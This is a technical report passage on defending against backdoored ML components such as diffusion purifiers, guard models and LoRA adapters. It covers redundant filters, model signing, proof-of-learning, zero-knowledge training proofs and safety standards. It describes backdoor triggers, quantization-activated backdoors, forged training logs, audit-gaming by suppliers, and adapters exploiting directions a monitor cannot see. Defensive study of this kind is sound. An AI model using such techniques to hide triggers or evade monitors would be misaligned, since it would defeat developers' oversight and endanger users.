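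Many published repairs are designed for classifiers. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025), for example, addresses backdoors that steer a classifier towards one label, and assumes the defender has a small set of clean examples. It describes repairing a finished model as harder than finding poisoned data before training. A denoiser has no labels, so methods that depend on a target label can't be applied to it directly. The fine-tuning data must also be free of poison, because poisoning even a small share of it can plant the DIFF2 backdoor.

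Changing a model can activate a backdoor. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) discusses backdoors that take effect only after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Such a model can look harmless when the developer examines or repairs the original file. According to the paper, defences against these backdoors are difficult to extend to traditional backdoors, and no universal defence exists. Since fine-tuning can also act as a trigger, a developer should test the model after all conversions and repairs.

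A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that a repair worked, even with careful testing. Researchers in published experiments know the trigger, so they can measure its success rate before and after the repair. The developer can measure only ordinary performance, which may be equally good whether or not the backdoor is gone. Confidence in the repair therefore depends on how closely the unknown backdoor resembles the ones in those experiments.

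### Two remedies for DIFF2

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues tested two countermeasures that leave the denoiser unchanged. The first, re-projection, limits how much the purifier can change each colour value in the incoming image. This should stop a malicious purifier from adding a harmful pattern.

| | Limit of 8 levels | Limit of 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 94.5% | 93.0% |
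| Accuracy on images with an ordinary attack | 33.4% | 83.9% |
| Attack success on triggered images | 85.6% | 87.4% |

Re-projection keeps the purifier's output close to its input. This doesn't stop the DIFF2 attack, because the harmful pattern is already in the incoming image and the backdoored purifier only has to leave it there.

The tighter limit also ruins the purifier's defence against ordinary attacks, probably because the errors that remain all point in the attacker's direction. Suppose an attack has raised a colour value by the full 8 levels. The purifier may then lower it by at most 8, which is just enough to restore the original. The limit therefore stops the purifier from making the value too low, but not from leaving it too high. A limit of 16 avoids most of this effect but does nothing about the trigger.

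The second remedy is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on manipulated images to label them correctly. Li and colleagues combined the backdoored purifier with four classifiers trained this way. They then adapted the attack by designing a stronger trigger against an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

| Classifier | Any wrong label, original attack | Any wrong label, adapted attack | Chosen label, original attack | Chosen label, adapted attack |
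|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 26.7% | 61.7% | 8.0% | 23.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 28.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 22.7% | 59.5% | 11.9% | 37.1% |
| Vision transformer | 28.4% | 55.2% | 10.1% | 20.2% |

Adversarial training almost completely stopped the original attack. The ResNet-50 misclassified 19.8% of ordinary images without a trigger, and the original trigger raised this to only 22.2%. Targeted attacks succeeded at rates close to chance.

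The protection reduced ordinary accuracy, which was between about 73% and 83% with these classifiers, compared with 89.0% for the backdoored purifier in the main experiment. The protection also weakened considerably once the attacker prepared for it, although the adapted attack needed a stronger trigger. Li and colleagues give the example of a blending weight of 0.2, four times the default, which can change a colour value by up to 51 of 255 levels. People or simple image checks would be more likely to notice such a pattern, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

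### A second filter

The developer can also design the system so that one faulty component can't cause harm alone. An obvious way is to add a second filter and block a message if either filter flags it. Suppose each filter misses 1% of harmful messages. If their failures are independent, both miss the same message with a probability of

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or 0.01%. Now suppose a tenth of each filter's failures are shared, so that whenever one filter fails in this way, the other does too. Safety engineers often describe this situation with a common-cause factor $\beta$, here 0.1. For a miss rate $p$, the probability that both filters miss a message is

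$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.00108$$

or about 0.1%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent failures. Almost all of it comes from the shared failures. A third filter with the same shared weakness would lower the total only from 0.108% to just over 0.100%. Extra filters also cause more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, two independent filters block almost 4%.

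Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent failures, since some messages are difficult for any filter. Suppose a tenth of harmful messages are difficult, and each filter misses 9.1% of those but only 0.1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is still 1%. Even if the two filters make independent mistakes on each message, both miss

$$0.9 \times 0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.091^2 \approx 0.00083$$

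or 0.083% of harmful messages. A developer should therefore test the pair together instead of multiplying the separate miss rates. Ruling out a joint miss rate of 0.01% at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 harmful messages without a joint miss.

Models derived from the same base model are likely to share more failures than unrelated models, and different brand names can hide their common origin. They start with the same weights, and fine-tuning may preserve much of the original behaviour, including a backdoor. Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard, for example, both descend from Llama 2, so a backdoor planted in Llama 2 could in principle survive in both.

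Separately trained models can share a weakness too, if one learned from the other's labels or if both used the same public dataset. The same poisoned web pages might affect models from two unrelated suppliers, because the number of documents needed to poison a model seems to depend little on its size.

### What redundancy does against a chosen trigger

The rates above describe harmful messages that arrive without a trigger. An attacker with a perfect trigger for the first filter raises its miss rate from 1% to 100%. If the trigger doesn't affect the second filter, the pair still misses only about 1%. If both filters respond to the trigger, the pair misses everything. The protection from a second filter therefore depends on whether it shares the backdoor, which can't be inferred from the filters' ordinary miss rates.

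Even a miss rate of 1% gives limited protection against a persistent attacker. Someone who tries 100 different messages, each with an independent 1% chance of passing the second filter, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting repeated attempts would help, provided the attacker can't open new accounts.

Redundancy could also help with purifiers. A developer could send each photograph separately through two purifiers, classify both results, and accept a label only when they agree. If one purifier is clean and the other contains the DIFF2 backdoor, Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures imply that the system would accept a wrong label for at most 11.6% of triggered images, which is the error rate with the clean purifier. The error rate with the backdoored purifier is 81.7%. On ordinary images, the error rates of 10.8% and 11.0% imply that the labels would disagree at most 21.8%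 of the time. The 11.6% bound assumes that one purifier is clean and that the attacker uses the same trigger as in the experiment, and a stronger trigger might survive both purifiers.

### Limited authority and a safe default

The developer can also restrict a component's actions. The backdoored agents built by Hu and colleagues downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server. If the surrounding system allows connections only to a short list of approved servers, and the attacker controls none of them, the download fails whatever the trigger was. The developer doesn't need to find the backdoor, but must make sure the model can't change the list or get around it.

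A guard model needs similar limits. The developer can let it block a message but not authorise anything, so a "safe" verdict never switches off the main model's own refusals or gives a user extra permissions. A triggered guard model then removes only one layer of protection. Limited authority can't prevent harm the guard model causes within its normal job, such as passing a forbidden message when no other check exists.

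The system also needs a rule for when two components disagree or one fails to answer. If wrongly blocking a message does little damage, the safe default is to block it. On a crisis helpline, blocking a call for help could cause serious harm, so a person should review the message quickly. An attacker may try to overwhelm the reviewers by sending many messages on which the filters disagree. Even without an attack, a service that handles a million messages a day with 2% disagreement would have 20,000 to review daily. At ten seconds each, that would take about 56 hours, or seven people working eight hours every day.

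## What can a supplier prove about origin and training?

A developer can limit the damage from a suspect component without the supplier's help. The supplier can also offer evidence about the component's origin and training, ranging from a signature on a file to a mathematical proof about the training run. Stronger evidence usually takes more resources to produce, and all of it requires the developer to trust someone.

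### From a hash to a signature

A matching hash shows that the developer has the same file as whoever published the hash. A digital signature also identifies the publisher. OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source software security, announced OMS, a common format for signing models.

Suppose a supplier releases a diffusion model as a weights file, a configuration file and some sampling code. The signing program hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest. The supplier then signs the manifest, so one signature covers all the files. According to OpenSSF, a manifest can also cover datasets. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the manifest becomes a statement in a standard format called in-toto. An envelope holds the statement and its signature, and a bundle holds the envelope. The bundle is a separate file, so signing doesn't change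 the model.

The supplier can sign with their own private key or use Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the supplier logs in to an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. Before loading the model, the developer runs a verification program. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the developer to name the account they expect the signature to come from and its login provider. The program recalculates every hash, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature. Verification fails if any weight has changed since the signing.

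Suppose the supplier planted the DIFF2 backdoor in the purifier before signing it. The program hashes the backdoored weights, the supplier signs those hashes, and the developer's copy matches them, so verification succeeds while the backdoor still works. The developer has learned that nobody altered the model after the supplier signed it, and which account to hold responsible.

Even this depends on the account holder keeping the account secure, and on the certificate service and login provider being honest. The developer must also know in advance which account to expect. If they accept any valid signature, an attacker can sign a doctored copy with their own account.

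Converting a model, for example by compressing it, also changes its hash, so the original signature no longer matches. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute models now influence a meaningful share of what ordinary users can run. The person who compressed a model can sign the new file, but the developer then has to either trust that person's account of where it came from or repeat the conversion and compare the results.

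### Bills of materials and signed build steps

An AI bill of materials lists a product's components, which can include datasets and base models as well as software. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes combining such lists with signed claims about how the supplier made the model. The training claims identify the datasets, code, software versions, settings, random seeds and hardware. The release claims cover the file format, any embedded code, the results of security scans and the permissions the model needs. Each claim includes the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach it to a different file.

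A program then checks the evidence before the model enters the developer's system, and admits, quarantines or blocks the model. In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The program quarantines it until somebody converts the file to a safer format or supplies the missing evidence. Tan and colleagues propose this approach and a plan for testing it, but there are no results yet on how many bad models it would stop or good ones it would delay.

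These records depend on the honesty of whoever writes them, since a supplier can sign a list that leaves out a poisoned dataset. Lying would be harder if a separate build service ran the training and signed the record, because the supplier would have to deceive or control the service. But even an accurate record can list a poisoned dataset, with its correct hash, if nobody noticed the poisoning. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors.

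### How many models come with this evidence?

There seems to be no published count of signed models for 2026. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing software, says that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting OMS, but it has an interest in the format's success and gives no numbers. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three registries for other software, but it predates the OMS announcement.

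Tan and colleagues write that suppliers rarely use cryptography to bind their claims about training and release to the files, and they design their system for models that arrive without trustworthy records. A developer should probably expect to receive such models. Some laws require suppliers to document their training, but the documentation can still be false.

### What a hash of the weights leaves out

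A model file can contain more than weights, and running the weights requires other software. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys backdoors in a network's architecture, the plan that determines which calculations the network performs and in what order. Even if the weights contain no backdoor, an attacker can add a branch to the architecture that does nothing until a trigger appears and then overrides the normal result.

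Retraining doesn't remove such a branch. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean ImageNet data. The architectural backdoor still worked on 96.2% of triggered images, while the success rate of an ordinary weight backdoor fell below 2%. People may also overlook the branch when they read the design. In a user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed one.

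An attacker can also tamper with the compiler, the program that translates a network into instructions for a particular processor. ImpNet demonstrates this attack by inserting a trigger detector during translation, so neither the original code nor the weights contain it. A developer could therefore check the hash and read the architecture but still run a backdoored model if the compiler is compromised.

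According to Childress and colleagues, a commercial scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 warnings of all kinds, including some about structures that resemble architectural backdoors. No public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger these structures, so they may be harmless.

For a diffusion model, the sampler and the program that generates the noise also matter. A tampered noise generator can inflate a robustness certificate even if the denoiser is sound. OMS can cover these files if the supplier includes them in the manifest, but it can't cover the developer's compiler, drivers or hardware. The developer can reduce the risk by taking only the weights from the supplier and getting the architecture and sampling code from a separate source they trust. This is practical for a well-known design such as OpenAI's diffusion model, whose code is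 public.

### Has an online model changed?

A developer who uses a model through an online service has no file to hash, so they may not notice if the supplier passes an evaluation with one model and later replaces it with a cheaper one. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) presents a test for such replacements in image generators, using only the images that the service returns.

The test begins with enrolment, when the supplier gives an auditor access to the approved generator. In the main experiments, the auditor collects 100,000 images to train the test and 10,000 to calibrate it. FARE divides each image into square patches and filters out most of the visible content, leaving faint, noise-like traces that are characteristic of the generator. A network learns to give patches with these traces a low score. Training uses no images from other generators, so FARE makes counterexamples by blurring,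 compressing or slightly altering images from the approved one.

An image's score is the average of its most suspicious patches:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_{(i)}$$

where $a_{(1)}$ is the highest patch score, $a_{(2)}$ the next highest, and so on. The auditor sets the threshold so that about 1% of approved images exceed it. After deployment, the auditor can check a single image against this threshold.

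Yao and Juarez report that FARE detected replacements more reliably than earlier methods, including changes to a similar model version and to cheaper settings. It was less reliable on single images when they allowed fewer than 1% false alarms, but testing small batches largely restored its performance. For example, suppose each image from the approved generator has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the auditor raises an alarm only if at least 3 of 20 images exceed it. If the errors are independent, a false alarm occurs about 0.1% of the time. If each image from a replacement has a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold, the auditor almost always detects the replacement. A supplier could weaken a batch test by mixing images from both generators, which is one reason Yao and Juarez concentrate on single images.

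The test assumes that the supplier is honest during enrolment. If the approved generator already contains a backdoor, FARE learns to accept its images. Yao and Juarez do not claim that the traces are impossible to forge. They tested one attacker who sees only whether the test accepts each image and another who knows the test's network completely. They did not test an attacker who trains a substitute for the test or changes the generation process to fool it.

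FARE's results also may not apply to purifiers. A purifier's output contains traces of the input photograph, and a backdoored copy of a purifier may produce nearly the same output as the clean one on ordinary images. For an online guard model, which returns only a verdict or a score, a developer could keep a private set of test messages, resend them periodically and check whether the answers have changed. This would reveal a careless replacement of the model, but a supplier who recognised the messages could send them to the old model.

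### Training logs that an auditor can re-run

None of this evidence shows that the stated training produced the weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that a supplier keep a log detailed enough for an auditor to repeat parts of the run. The log contains the training data, the weights saved at regular intervals, and a list of the examples used between consecutive saves.

The auditor picks an interval, loads the saved weights $W_t$ and repeats the next $k$ training steps. If this produces weights $W'_{t+k}$, the auditor accepts the interval when

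$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights. The threshold $\delta$ has to allow for rounding differences between computers. To save time, the auditor checks only some of the intervals, starting with those where the weights changed most. For OpenAI's diffusion model, 1,000 saved versions would take up about 2.2 terabytes.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) aims mainly to show who did the computing work behind a model, for instance after a theft. It counts a log as a dishonest forgery only if making it takes less computation than honest training. The paper argues that a thief would need more computation to fake the log than to train a model.

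Other researchers soon disputed this. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that an attacker could pass the check by slightly modifying training examples so that they moved the weights in the direction the attacker needed. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes a forgery that combines a short stretch of real training with one large final jump to the stolen weights, using less total computation than the original training. The tolerance for rounding makes forgery easier. A smaller $\delta$ would make it harder but would also cause the check to reject more logs from honest suppliers, unless the supplier and the auditor control the order of every calculation.

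Unlike a thief, a supplier hiding a backdoor has already trained the model and would willingly use extra computing time to produce a false log that omits the poisoned data. If the only defence against forgery is the computation it takes, the log is therefore weak evidence that the supplier used no poisoned data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that after a successful forgery, two logs with different training examples lead to the same final model, and nobody can tell from the logs which examples the supplier used.

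*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) addresses this question more directly, with a protocol called proof of training data. The supplier again provides saved weights, settings and the order of the data. The auditor reruns a few segments of training and divides the difference between the resulting weights and the supplier's by the distance the weights moved in that segment, so that a small error still counts when the weights moved little. On every segment, the auditor also runs checks that need less compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the error on held-out data or unusually large changes in the weights.

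The checks that take little compute matter because repeating a few training segments gives poor coverage. If the supplier falsified one segment out of 1,000, an auditor who repeats 10 at random has a 1% chance of picking it, and would have to repeat 950 for a 95% chance. If the supplier falsified 100 segments, 10 random checks would find at least one about 65% of the time. The falsified part could be small, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, though poison confined to one segment might not survive the rest of the training.

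Both protocols require the auditor to have the data, the weights and suitable hardware. A developer who lacks these has to trust an auditor who has them, and the supplier has to trust that auditor with its trade secrets.

### Statements signed by hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what they ran. When the program starts, the chip calculates the program's hash. It later signs that hash, together with any results the program supplies, using a private key that the manufacturer put in the chip. A training program could include the hashes of its dataset, settings and finished weights in those results. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and checks that the program's hash matches source code that they or somebody they trust has reviewed.

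With hardware attestation, the chip does ordinary arithmetic, so it should take much less computation than a cryptographic proof, and an auditor doesn't need to repeat the work. However, a large training run uses many processors, and the evidence must cover all of them and the connections between them.

The developer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. The supplier, who may be the attacker, often physically possesses the machine during the run. Researchers have extracted signing keys from commercial processors, and anyone with such a key can sign false statements. Attestation is therefore more convincing when an independent data centre runs the machines, though the developer must then trust the data centre too.

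### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The supplier first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the dataset and the weights. The commitment hides both but prevents the supplier from changing them later. The supplier then proves that the agreed training procedure, applied to the committed data, produces the committed weights.

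The verifier doesn't have to repeat the training because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose the supplier claims that multiplying two matrices, $A$ and $B$, gives $C$. The verifier can choose a list of random numbers $r$ and check whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. If the numbers come from a very large finite set, a false $C$ has almost no chance of passing. Proofs of training extend this idea with a method called sumcheck, so the verifier never needs to see the matrices. For functions that are harder to express as sums and products, these proofs use tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

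Generating the proof takes most of the computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the last, and it often involves random choices. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) began with logistic regression, one of the simplest models. In their test, the supplier's side took close to an hour of preparation and nearly 10 minutes for the proof itself.

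*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extends proofs of training to VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters. Its system, Kaizen, proves each training step and folds that proof into the previous one. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps the training took. But the supplier needs 15 minutes to prove each step with a batch of 16 images. One pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take 3,125 steps, or about a month. At that speed, proving the 8,100 additional steps for which someone trained OpenAI's 512-pixel diffusion model would take 84 days, and that model is far larger than VGG-11.

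For language models, researchers have reduced the work by proving only LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of small matrices, whose product the model adds to those weights. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved such training steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their proof covers computing the model's output for a training example, calculating the update to each trainable number, and applying those updates. With one example per step, proving took 122 to 249 seconds, and creating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds.

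Proving training on a single example is much easier than proving it for a whole guard model. One pass over Shieldstral's 54.1 million samples would take about 209 years to prove on one graphics processor, at the fastest speed Liao and colleagues measured for a model of that size. Many processors could share the work, and larger batches might make it more efficient, but ordinary training would still take far less computation.

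*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a proving time of 16.8 seconds per step for small LoRA matrices and text of 2,048 tokens. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take just under two days, and a laptop can check the combined proof in 132 milliseconds. This suggests that proving a modest fine-tuning run could be practical for a supplier. The proof would cover only the fine-tuning, so it would not rule out a backdoor already in the base model.

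Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that any proof covering every training step must require more computation as training gets longer, and they look for another way to establish that the supplier trained the model correctly. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also avoids proving every step, but it proves only how well the finished model performs on chosen text and does not show what data or procedure produced the model.

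In this protocol, the auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable results. The auditor reveals the test text only after the supplier has committed to the weights. The supplier then runs the model on the text and proves that the committed weights produced the stated result. The following table compares this with the proofs of training.

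| Source and model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, logistic regression | About 1,000 | A complete training run | 10 minutes, plus an hour of preparation | 30 seconds |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, VGG-11 | 10 million | One step with 16 images | 15 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues, OPT-13B | 13 billion | One LoRA step with one example | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 3.7 seconds |
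| Liang and colleagues, four models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One evaluation of 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds, plus 138 to 206 for commitments | Under 0.5 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues, largest model | 13 billion | One evaluation of 512 tokens | 131 seconds, plus commitments | Under 0.5 seconds |

The last two rows are estimates because Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the times, instead of producing one complete proof for a real model. They also prove the evaluation on a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers. A developer would need to check that the product uses the same copy, because some backdoors take effect only when a model changes number format.

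A proof of evaluation is more useful for an online service whose supplier keeps the weights secret, since a developer who has the weights can run the test themselves. The supplier can also prove that the committed model produced a particular answer, which would expose a replacement more reliably than a test like FARE. Liao and colleagues cite a system that produces such a proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. That is too slow for every message in a busy filter, but a developer could demand proofs for a random sample.

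### Proving one property by construction

A supplier may be able to prove one useful property of a model without proving how they trained it. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026), a September preprint, does this for LoRA adapters, the small sets of matrices that a fine-tuning service can deliver separately from a public base model.

Dahlem and Vieira start with a monitor, a program that checks some of a language model's internal values for signs of trouble. In GPT-2, each token has 768 internal values at each layer. A simple monitor that measures how one part of the attention mechanism compares tokens can detect changes in only 128 independent directions. It cannot detect changes in the other 640, but an adapter could respond to them. Dahlem and Vieira found that they could not tell honest adapters from backdoored ones by measuring activity in those 640 directions, because both kinds used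 them.

They therefore have the supplier build the adapter so that it can't read those directions. Let $M$ be the matrix that describes what the monitor sees. A LoRA adapter is a product $BA$, where $A$ reads the internal values and $B$ writes the result. The supplier constructs $A$ as $CM$, for some secret matrix $C$. For any change $x$ that the monitor can't see, $Mx = 0$, and so

$$BAx = BCMx = 0$$

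The change does not affect the adapter's output, whatever $B$ and $C$ contain. The supplier then proves in zero knowledge that $A - CM = 0$, without revealing $A$ or $C$. The proof takes 6.4 to 48 seconds to generate, less than 0.35 seconds to check, and about 6 kilobytes to store. On a model with half a billion parameters, adapters built this way kept 98% to 99% of their usefulness on two instruction tasks.

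The developer can verify this property without trusting the supplier or knowing the training data. But the proof covers only what the adapter adds. The base model may still respond to invisible changes, and the adapter may contain a backdoor that responds to visible ones, which the monitor would receive but still have to recognise as a problem. Dahlem and Vieira also exclude an online service that loads a different adapter after the check. For a guard model delivered as an adapter, the certificate would rule out backdoors in the adapter that respond to invisible changes, provided the developer runs the matching monitor.

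### What a valid proof of training leaves open

Even a complete proof of training establishes only that

$$h = \mathrm{Train}(S_{\text{train}})$$

where $h$ is the model and $S_{\text{train}}$ is the committed training data, including any random numbers. If the data contain poisoned examples, a correct training procedure learns from them and the proof is still valid. If the supplier chose the random numbers to hide a backdoor, the equation also holds.

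*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes audits in which the supplier commits to the data and weights once, then answers further questions about them with proofs. If somebody later discovers a trigger, an auditor could ask whether it appears in the committed training data. The commitment doesn't help the auditor think of the right question before somebody discovers the trigger.

A supplier can also exploit proofs about a model's performance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack by a supplier who knows the auditor's test data before committing to the model. The supplier builds a training set in which the audit examples have correct labels and many near-copies of them have wrong ones. A model trained on this set by an ordinary procedure answers the audit examples correctly but gets most other inputs wrong.

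The resulting model can score over 99% on the audit data and below 30% on new data from the same source. A proof of correct training doesn't expose the attack, because the supplier did carry out the training. A statistical comparison of the training and audit data may not expose it either, since the supplier can add extra copies of the audit examples until the two sets look alike. The main experiments used decision trees and tables of personal data, such as income and credit records. Luck and colleagues describe their results for neural networks as preliminary, so the figures may not hold for a guard model or an image classifier.

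A review of nine published certification schemes classed six as at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were vulnerable only if the auditor used public data, which the schemes' descriptions allowed. The underlying cryptography was sound in every case. The schemes correctly proved a result for one dataset, but an auditor could mistake it for a result about the model's performance in use.

One remedy is to fix the order of events. The supplier commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and only after that does the supplier prove the result. Liang and colleagues use the same order. If the auditor draws $n$ examples independently, the chance that the measured error rate is misleading by more than $\delta$ is at most

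$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.02$, this is about 0.0007. The auditor accepts the model if its measured error is no more than $\delta$ above the agreed limit. The auditor can then be confident that the true error is no more than $2\delta$, or 4 percentage points, above the limit. Each audit needs new examples, because a supplier who has seen the old ones can train the next model on them.

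This stops a supplier from passing with a model that fails on ordinary inputs, but not with one that has a hidden trigger. A supplier could commit to a purifier with the DIFF2 backdoor, test it on 10,000 fresh photographs and honestly prove that it performed well.

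## How do safety standards treat a component of unknown origin?

Makers of medical devices, industrial machinery and cars often use software written by another company without seeing how it was developed. Their safety standards allow this on certain conditions, mostly by accepting other evidence in place of the missing development record. That evidence works better for accidental faults than for a deliberately hidden trigger.

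### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 is the main international standard for medical device software. According to LIMSWiki's *IEC 62304*, the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2006, amended it in 2015 and confirmed it in 2023. The standard has a category called software of unknown provenance (SOUP). Team Consulting's *Using Software of Unknown Provenance (SOUP) in medical devices* says SOUP covers software not developed specifically for a medical device, and software without adequate records of its development. A downloaded diffusion model fits both descriptions.

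A company might use a third-party generative model to clean photographs of skin before a classifier looks for signs of cancer. In place of a development record, the company notes exactly which version it uses and states what the model must do in the device. It also checks the supplier's list of known faults, considers how a failure could harm a patient, and tests the model in the device. The amount of work depends on the possible harm. According to MedDeviceGuide, software that cannot injure anyone needs little more than identification and a review of known faults. If a non-serious injury is possible, the company also needs written requirements, a search for published vulnerabilities and a documented test plan. The requirements are strictest where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone.

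A model with a backdoor could pass all of these checks. The supplier won't list a backdoor if it doesn't know about it or wants to hide it. The written requirements don't help much either, because nobody can specify the correct output for every possible image. For example, a backdoored purifier could meet a requirement to preserve visible signs of disease in 99% of test photographs.

Another rule in IEC 62304 is more useful against triggers. When a manufacturer assigns its software a safety class, it must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 100%. Only measures outside the software, such as a hardware limit or a doctor's check, can justify a lower class. A developer who reasons this way about a purifier works out what happens to the patient if it returns the worst possible image, and doesn't need to estimate the chance of a backdoor. The method comes from ISO 14971, a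 risk management standard that Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* describes as a prerequisite for IEC 62304.

### Proven in use

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as a controller that shuts down an overheating boiler. It allows the use of existing software if the developer can show that the supplier followed the standard, that the software is "proven in use", or that a later assessment makes up for development that didn't follow the standard.

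The developer can't show that the supplier followed the standard, because it lacks the necessary record. A later assessment requires documented testing and review of every part of the design and code. Most of a diffusion model's design is in its weights, and nobody knows how to review 552 million numbers in this way, so the remaining option is to rely on operating experience.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), technical specification 61508-3-1, sets conditions for claiming that software is proven in use. The developer must document every combination of inputs, order of execution and timing that the claim covers. Those combinations must have occurred in the earlier use with the same relative frequency as in the new one. The hardware and the pattern of demands on the software must also be identical. According to the specification,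 the claim may be hard to demonstrate for analogue inputs. Photographs begin as analogue measurements of light, which never repeat exactly.

An attacker violates the condition on frequency. A filter may have handled ten million messages without receiving the trigger, and then receive it in every message the attacker sends. The IEC suggests dividing the inputs mathematically into groups to make the documentation manageable. A developer could group photographs by subject and lighting, and show that each group was common in earlier use. But this assumes that the software treats all members of a group alike. A photograph with a faint trigger belongs to the same group as the photograph without it, but a backdoored purifier treats the two differently.

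The claim is available only for the two lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs), which set how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. For a function in frequent use, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. A filter that receives 100 harmful messages an hour would have to miss fewer than 1 in 10 million. Supporting that figure by testing would take about 30 million harmful messages without a miss. IEC 61508 was not written for content moderation, but the comparison shows how much operating experience is needed to call a component "proven".

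The developer's other evidence can vary in rigour. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, reproduces an informal scale of rigour from the standard. The last column of the table below applies that scale to a denoiser.

| Level of rigour | Meaning | Possible evidence for a denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Few or no objective criteria for acceptance | Cleaning some photographs and judging the results |
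| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence | Meeting an error limit on every item in a list of subjects and lighting conditions |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the property holds | A certified radius from randomized smoothing |

The standard recommends at least R1 rigour for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available rigour for SIL 4. A developer can reach R3 for a narrow property, such as resistance to tiny changes, and still have only R1 evidence for everything else.

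An update also ends the operating history. With conventional software, a developer can compare two versions line by line and may be able to show that a change to the date display cannot affect the calculation of a dose. Fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so usually no part of the model stays the same and keeps its history. For medical devices, MedDeviceGuide similarly says that after any update to a SOUP component, the manufacturer has to assess the update's effect on the device and verify again that the component meets the requirements.

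Even a successful claim replaces only some of the standard's requirements. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* explains that the developer still has to meet those on random hardware faults and on how the system behaves when it detects a fault.

### Components developed out of context

Suppliers design many car parts before they know which vehicle will use them. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier records its assumptions about how a vehicle will use the part and which safety requirements the part must meet, then develops it to the standard. The car maker later compares those assumptions with the real vehicle. If one is wrong, someone must change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

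A written list of assumptions would help anyone who downloads a denoiser. It could include the image size, the range of pixel values, the noise level, the sampler and the number format of the weights. Results with one sampler may not hold for another, so the developer needs to know which settings the supplier tested.

However, this approach makes up only for a missing context. The supplier of an out-of-context part must still have followed ISO 26262 and have the development records to show it. A denoiser that a research group trained without following the standard doesn't qualify, even if somebody carefully lists the assumptions afterwards. ISO 26262 has a separate procedure for qualifying existing software, which requires specifying what the software must do and testing it against that specification. For a denoiser, the specification would again be incomplete and the tests would be unlikely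 to include the trigger.

A backdoored component works correctly as long as no input contains the trigger, but a supplier is unlikely to list that condition among the component's assumptions. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks on vehicles.

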